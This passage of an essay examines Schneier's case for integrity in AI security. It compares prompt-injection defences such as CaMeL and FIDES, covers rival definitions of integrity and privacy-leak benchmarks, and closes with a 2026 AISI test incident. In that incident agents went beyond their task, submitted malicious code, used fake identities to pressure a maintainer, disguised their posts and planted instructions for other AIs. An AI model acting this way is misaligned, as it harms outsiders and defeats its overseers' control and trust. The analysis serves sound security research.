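Costa and colleagues measured how much label checks hinder agents using AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. They ran the agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o and paired the tasks with planted attacks. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. With label checks switched on, no attack succeeded against any of the designs, once the team had removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each design completed without an attack.

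| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES's completion rate is 8 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary agent with the same checks. But its average over the four settings is 50 per cent, compared with about 84 per cent for an agent with no checks. Many of the banking failures resemble the plumber's bill. The user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the checks stop the transaction.

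Estimates of CaMeL's task completion vary more. Its designers reported in 2025 that it completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls these results "comparable". Designers of rival defences reported much lower figures. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. *AgentSys* (2026) also reported that CaMeL completed about 30 per cent of tasks, using the small model GPT-4o-mini. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five models and found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the models.

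Part of the difference may come from the set-up. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before the tool returns any, so it needs the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, and that CaMeL's designers added it for their own tests.

These results only partly fit the trilemma. Checking a label takes almost no time and does not rely on AI. The extra work for the models depends on the design. For agents that operate a computer, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a CaMeL-style system and 29.6 times for a FIDES-style one, which sends the whole history back to the planning model at every step. The designs more consistently reduce the range of tasks the agent can do. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes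 a trade-off between flexibility and security, which fits the measurements better than one involving speed.

Asking a person for approval also takes time. The user could check the account number before approving the plumber's payment, but Willison worries that people who see too many such requests will approve them all.

The trade-off also seems to be shrinking. With OpenAI's stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, up from 41. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that a newer design called Randori achieved near-perfect security and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent. If that result holds outside the benchmark, the trilemma is more a limitation of the agents of 2025 than a permanent one.

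### Personal data kept apart

The plumber's payment could also go through if the assistant had a trustworthy place to look up the account number. In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (December 2025), Schneier proposed keeping each person's data in a store separate from the AI systems that use it. The store would collect data from many sources and serve any model the person chose. It would let the person control and audit access, resist both spying and tampering, and be easy to use. It would also be able to prove to others, such as a bank considering a loan, that its data was accurate. Schneier argued that separation would let security engineers improve the store without waiting for AI companies. He again disclosed his work for Inrupt on such a system.

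A store like this could hold the plumber's account number from an earlier, verified payment. The assistant would take only the amount from the new email, and a spending limit could cap the loss if that amount were false.

But separate storage does not stop prompt injection. An assistant with permission to read the store can still open a malicious email and send the data to a stranger. Mark Thompson, a reader of Schneier's blog, pointed out that if the model fetches the data, the system may also be relying on the model to enforce the access rules. Thompson wanted the logic that authorises access kept separate from the model too, as CaMeL does with its interpreter.

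### Unreliable foundations

In the October essay, Raghavan and Schneier also wrote that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". A reader objected that shops and hospitals are fairly reliable although they depend on fallible people. Engineers do something similar with redundancy. Suppose three sensors each report whether a valve is open, and each is wrong with probability *p* = 0.01, independently of the others. A majority vote is wrong only if at least two of them are:

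3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.0003

Three unreliable sensors thus make a system that is wrong about 3 times in 10,000.

The calculation holds only if the models fail independently, and language models often fail together. Three copies of one model that read the same malicious email may all make the same mistake. Using different models helps less than one might hope. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes a test in which a model from Anthropic checked a web page's code and one from OpenAI checked a picture of the page. One attack got past both kinds of check, even at a setting strict enough to cause many false alarms.

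CaMeL instead assumes that the model is unreliable and relies on the interpreter. Six months before the October essay, Schneier wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) that CaMeL seemed like "an important advance". The October essay is more dismissive of separate models, which it says double the attack surface. That objection is weaker for CaMeL, because its quarantined model has no tools to misuse.

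The interpreter and its rules must be correct. When *The LLMbda Calculus* tested CaMeL with its policies switched off, the privileged model twice wrote a plan that turned a file's contents into tool calls, and the attacks succeeded. The claim about foundations therefore holds for the part that enforces the rules, but a system can tolerate an unreliable model above it.

Formal verification can make that part more reliable. It means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, with a computer checking each step of the proof. An anonymous reader of Schneier on Security suggested using it on code that a language model writes. The programmer would specify what the code should do, and an automated theorem prover would check that it does.

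This weakens the trilemma's premise that AI cannot help with checking. A model could also write the proof, and nobody would have to trust the model, because the proof checker rejects faulty proofs. The result would still depend on the checker and on people having stated the right property.

Nikolaou and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent's plans. Their CaMeLoT system turns a CaMeL plan into a diagram of every path it could take, and checks the paths before the agent uses any tool. One of their rules covers payments:

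**AG**(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

**AG** means "always, on every path", and "tainted" means that a value came from an untrusted source. The rule is therefore that the agent never sends money if the recipient or the amount is tainted. If a plan breaks the rule, CaMeLoT returns the path that breaks it so that the model can fix the plan. The method sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops. It would also reject the plumber's bill, but before the agent had done any work on it.

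Such a proof shows that the software will follow the rule, but it cannot show whether the plumber did the work. A signature on the email cannot show this either, because a thief who had taken over the plumber's account could sign a forged bill.

Neither method shows that the model understood the request. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted description of one large payment, so the agent saw only trusted amounts and dates. It judged the payment suspicious and changed the password. The agent followed every rule, but the labels could not show whether the payment was suspicious.

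## Responses and revisions, 2025 to 2026

Few people have published a sustained rebuttal of Schneier's argument. Most objections come from readers in comment sections, and the most probing ones are about what "integrity" means.

### Does integrity include truth?

Two hours after Schneier posted *The Age of Integrity* on his blog in June 2025, a reader named Clive Robinson replied that "integrity" was the wrong word. He defined integrity as data travelling from one point to another without any change that matters to later processing. If someone types false data into a computer and the computer passes it on intact, the data has integrity but the result is still garbage. The main problem with AI is whether the input is true, which Robinson considered a separate question.

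This is close to Biba's position in the 1970s. Robinson set the boundary there because data begins at a sensor. A thermometer records a room's temperature as a number, and cryptography can protect that number from then on, but it cannot verify that the number matched the room's actual temperature.

Another reader, "lurker", accepted that this might be true of separate components. But lurker wrote that for the whole system to be integrous, it has to preserve integrity across the step from the world to the data, and that was the problem Schneier had set.

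Robinson answered that nobody can solve the problem, because any measurement leaves room for a covert channel. Suppose a sensor reports 20.374 degrees and adds a check digit of 6, the last digit of the sum of the others (16). The third decimal place doesn't matter to anyone, so a rigged sensor could report 20.375 instead, with a check digit of 7. Both readings pass inspection, but the digits of the second form 203757, a multiple of three, which an accomplice's software downstream could treat as a signal to skip an identity check. Robinson concluded that integrity cannot cross the boundary between two independent systems and is at best probabilistic.

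The example shows that a valid check digit does not prove that a sensor is trustworthy. Thermometers can still be useful, since the trick needs an attacker at both ends and leaves the temperature correct to a thousandth of a degree. In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense dealt with covert channels by setting the maximum speed it would tolerate. Engineers could treat accuracy the same way. No sensor is perfectly correct, but a manufacturer can promise readings within half a degree and test whether the sensor meets that limit.

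A third reader, Gary Stoneburner, suggested that the adjective Schneier was looking for might be "correct", since high-integrity software is highly correct. At the RSA Conference in March 2026, Schneier said that integrity "is about being correct", but SC Media reported that he still preferred "integrous". The two words differ, because a database with no checks may be correct by luck without being integrous in Schneier's sense.

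### Two hard cases

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the leak to a bug in a software library. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in a queue, and the next person whose request used that connection could receive it. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline while it fixed the bug.

Ottenheimer and Schneier list this as a failure of storage integrity, but the stored conversations were accurate and unaltered. The system had answered one user's request with another user's data, which is a processing error. The cause was therefore a failure of integrity in the broad sense, but the main harm was to confidentiality. The repair also reduced availability somewhat for users.

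The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a different kind of hard case because the faulty update reached customers exactly as CrowdStrike had sent it and so had perfect integrity by Robinson's definition. The update required the security program to use 21 values when it had only 20, so the program read past the end of its data and Windows crashed. At the RSA Conference, Schneier asked whether this was a cyber incident, since there was no malicious actor. He called it "definitely an integrity failure" and said that such failures are security failures if they cause widespread harm.

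Both cases fit the broad definition, but so does almost any serious bug, because a bug makes a program compute the wrong thing. A database that shows a file to the wrong person has applied its access rules incorrectly. If every such error is an integrity failure, then integrity failures cause most breaches of confidentiality and many outages, and integrity ranks first of the three goals almost by definition. Schneier's test of widespread harm limits which bugs count as security failures, but it doesn't distinguish integrity from the other two goals.

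CrowdStrike's bad update caused a loss of availability, and it helps to consider the cause and the harm separately. A hospital that depends on such software can ask for better testing of updates, but it also needs a way to treat patients when the testing fails.

### Which goal comes first

Other specialists rank the three goals differently. In November 2025 the cryptographer Jon Callas wrote on a mailing list that as he gets older and more experienced, he increasingly thinks availability matters most. Gutmann (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, added that integrity in turn matters more than confidentiality. They were not answering Schneier, and Gutmann's message mentions neither him nor AI.

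Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, argued that much secrecy only makes up for missing integrity. A 16-digit card number has to stay secret because anyone who knows it can try to spend the owner's money. If the card signed each payment, a thief could not spend money with the number alone. The argument works well for payments and passwords, although the card's signing key would still have to stay secret. It does not extend to diagnoses or private conversations, where people value secrecy for its own sake.

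In a comment on Schneier's essay, Robinson thought that users and operators mostly care more about confidentiality than integrity. That could be true even if Gutmann is right about what they need.

None of these writers gives figures for the losses, and there is probably no single ranking of confidentiality, integrity and availability that suits every system. Schneier and Ottenheimer wrote in March 2025 that the goals matter "to different degrees in different contexts" before they put integrity first for AI. An ambulance dispatcher may prefer a system with a few wrong addresses to one that is down. For an unsupervised payment agent, a delayed payment usually costs less than a forged one. Label checks on AI agents trade availability for integrity in this way, refusing the plumber's genuine bill in order to stop false ones.

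### Rival definitions

Banerjee and Aarne agree with Schneier that integrity is the neglected goal, but they define it much more narrowly, as a system being free from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour. They argue that market incentives protect availability, because an outage immediately costs a company money. They say that RAND, a research organisation, has at least studied confidentiality in detail, in its work on protecting model weights (the numbers that training produces), but they found no equivalent for integrity that maps the threats and sets security levels.

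The word "secret" lets their definition cover changes that might be authorised. A chief executive may have the authority to change a model, for example, but a hidden instruction to favour the chief executive's interests would still be secret. The definition excludes honest mistakes and seems to exclude prompt injection, which does not change the model, its training data or its infrastructure. Schneier's argument about agents relies heavily on prompt injection, so the two sides agree on the ranking but worry about different attacks.

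A paper with a similar title, *AI Integrity: A New Paradigm for Verifiable AI Governance* (2026), moves further from the security meaning of integrity by defining it as verifiable transparency about the values, evidence and reasoning behind an AI's output. Under this definition, an AI's integrity apparently depends on whether others can see and check how it reached an answer, not on whether the answer is correct.

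Surveys of agent security divide the concept up. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) keeps the CIA triad and adds four kinds of integrity. Suppose an email with a forged bill persuades an assistant to pay a thief:

- **Interaction and trust integrity** fails when the assistant treats the email as if the user had written it.
- **Goal integrity** fails when the assistant starts to pursue the thief's objective.
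- **Action and authorization integrity** fails when it sends the money.
- **State and knowledge integrity** fails if it saves the thief's account number and uses it again next month.

Dividing integrity into kinds is more useful to an engineer than using one broad term, because each kind suggests a different place for a check. The last kind also explains why catching the false payment may not be enough, since the account number stays in memory.

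Kim and colleagues keep integrity close to its narrow sense and add a fourth goal, contextual security, which requires an agent's context and actions to stay in line with what the user wants. They derive it from Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) divides contextual security into source authorization, task alignment, action alignment and data isolation, and treats a violation of any of them as a breach. Context matters because the same sentence can be a command or an attack. For example, "Delete the old files" is ordinary in a user's request but suspicious on a web page.

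These definitions overlap with Schneier's, but this is not evidence that he influenced them, because the triad is about fifty years old and contextual integrity came from privacy research. Researchers also have not settled on a vocabulary. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) leaves open whether the existing terms are sufficient for agents or the field needs new ones.

### Schneier's own changes of emphasis

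Schneier has continued to present the history of three eras in his talks, including one for the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Seminar Series*, and his advice to engineers has become more specific.

At the RSA Conference, Schneier said integrous design requires designers to authenticate sources, validate data and set detailed access controls. He said they should also give each program only the permissions it needs, keep a list of their software's components and show people how far they can trust the data. In AI systems, he said, they should strictly separate content from commands.

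Most of this list is established practice. Saltzer and Schroeder, for example, recommended minimal permissions in 1975. The exception is separating content from commands, which is what agents most need. CaMeL and similar designs attempt this in the software around the model.

Schneier also set a very high standard for trust, saying that if nobody can guarantee that an AI won't be compromised, "then it can't be trusted". Yet his examples of integrity in human affairs were double-entry bookkeeping, copy editing, peer review and the exchange of evidence before a trial, which all catch errors without guaranteeing that none remain. People still rely on audited accounts, and they have insurance and courts for when the auditors are wrong.

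Readers of the technology site Slashdot had already made a similar point about the October 2025 essay on OODA loops, which Evron had summarised there in *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?*. One reader asked whether the same criticism applied to web browsers, which also run untrusted material. Another recommended filtering what goes into the model, what it sends to its tools and what comes out. The browser is a fair comparison because browser makers confined each page to limit the damage a hostile one could do, rather than waiting for pages to become trustworthy. But a browser can confine a page without understanding it, whereas an agent is useful because it acts on what it reads.

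#### Leaks as integrity failures

In August 2026, Schneier's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) described contextual integrity as part of his thinking about AI and integrity. He quoted the results of CIMemories, a benchmark that tests whether models with long-term memory reveal the right facts in the right setting. The benchmark uses invented users with more than 100 personal attributes each and gives the models a range of tasks. For example, an assistant might need to mention a user's illness in a letter to a doctor but should leave it out of a letter to a landlord.

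Some leading models leaked up to 69 per cent of attributes inappropriately. OpenAI's GPT-5 did much better on a single task, with a violation rate of 0.1 per cent. The rate rose to 9.6 per cent over 40 tasks, and to 25.1 per cent when the researchers ran the same prompt five times, because the model leaked different facts each time. Testing one task once would have missed most of the violations. Telling models to be careful with privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

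A reader, GregW, commented that integrity means something different when a system's answers can vary between runs, and suggested taking a vote across several runs. Voting could help prevent leaks only if it happened before any answer left the system.

A second paper that Schneier quoted offers more encouraging evidence about training. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers, with only 700 artificial examples. The training substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure without making the models worse at their tasks, and the improvement carried over to a separate benchmark.

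These findings about AI agents are serious, but they only weakly support putting integrity ahead of confidentiality, because the leaked facts were accurate, as were the smart speaker's recordings.

#### Attacks on AI and attacks by AI

Schneier made a larger change in a keynote at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026, which he published as an essay in November. *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026) distinguishes attacks on AI systems, attacks in which people use AI as a tool, and hacking that AIs do unprompted. He considers attacks on AI systems the least important of the three and unprompted hacking potentially the most destabilising.

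This is compatible with the essays of 2025, but it narrows their claim about integrity. *The Age of Integrity* used prompt injection and data poisoning, which are ways for people to hack AI, to argue that integrity is the biggest security problem for anyone building an AI system. That was advice to builders, whereas the later claim concerns society as a whole. Integrity may be the main problem in securing AI systems even if it is not the main security problem that AI creates. For example, a bank that deploys an agent should worry about forged instructions even if the public has more to fear from an AI that finds loopholes in banking law.

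Schneier gave a talk on "integrous AI" in late October, after the keynote. In November, he divided the field of AI security into security of AI, security with AI and security from AI, and urged researchers to work on all three (Schneier, 2026, *AI Security*).

Schneier calls the unprompted kind of hacking "genie behaviour". *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes it as a gap between a wish as stated and as intended. The paper gives the example of an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations, and proposes a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. In an older example from the November essay, a researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things. All the readings the robot received were accurate, but it had no sensors at the back, so it learned to drive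 backwards.

### Misbehaviour without an attacker

The robot vacuum is a minor example of a problem that became serious in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing seven models on a hacking exercise in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connected and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do.

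AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

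Nobody had hacked the agents or fed them hostile text. Whether their integrity failed depends partly on the run. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it had to go beyond the task's scope to finish. Schneier's broad definition of integrity covers this kind of bad input. In other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed and went beyond the task anyway.

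The broad definition gives no clear answer for those runs, because it requires correct processing but does not specify the standard for correctness. The agents followed the wording of AISI's prompt but did not do what AISI wanted. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the prompt and thought that the models had broken no rules but had found loopholes in them, which he called genie behaviour rather than an integrity failure.

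The case is clearer under the narrower definitions. Nobody secretly modified the model, so its integrity was intact by Banerjee and Aarne's standard. Goal integrity was also intact, because *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* defines it as the absence of redirection by an adversary. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a separate property, intent preservation, which can be violated without an attacker. It requires an agent's behaviour to stay consistent with three trusted sources: the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's design. An agent that deceived strangers would probably fail this test if someone had written down the relevant policy. AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering, because earlier models had not seemed to require that instruction.

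AISI used the word "alignment", which its October follow-up (AISI, 2026) defined as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. That seems a better word than "integrity" for the runs with sound instructions. If "integrity" also meant acting as intended, it would cover most of AI alignment, and engineers would lose a term for whether someone has tampered with a system.

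The follow-up research also casts doubt on the comparison with a genie, which grants a wish literally because the wisher left something out. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results. A longer list of rules would help with loopholes, but it may not help much when a model can state that an attack would harm real people and attacks anyway.

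Minimal permissions, one of Schneier's design measures, would have helped, because an agent without open internet access cannot write to strangers. Two of his other measures would not have helped: authenticating the source of the instructions, which did come from AISI, and separating content from commands. AISI has since tightened network access, added live monitoring and begun checking that each task has a solution within the rules.

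The agents' victims, however, faced an integrity attack in the traditional sense, because the malicious code would have corrupted software that other people relied on. An agent also hid instructions for other AI tools to find, which is prompt injection with an AI as the attacker. A software project's maintainer has to check such a contribution the same way whether it came from a criminal or from an agent trying to finish a test.
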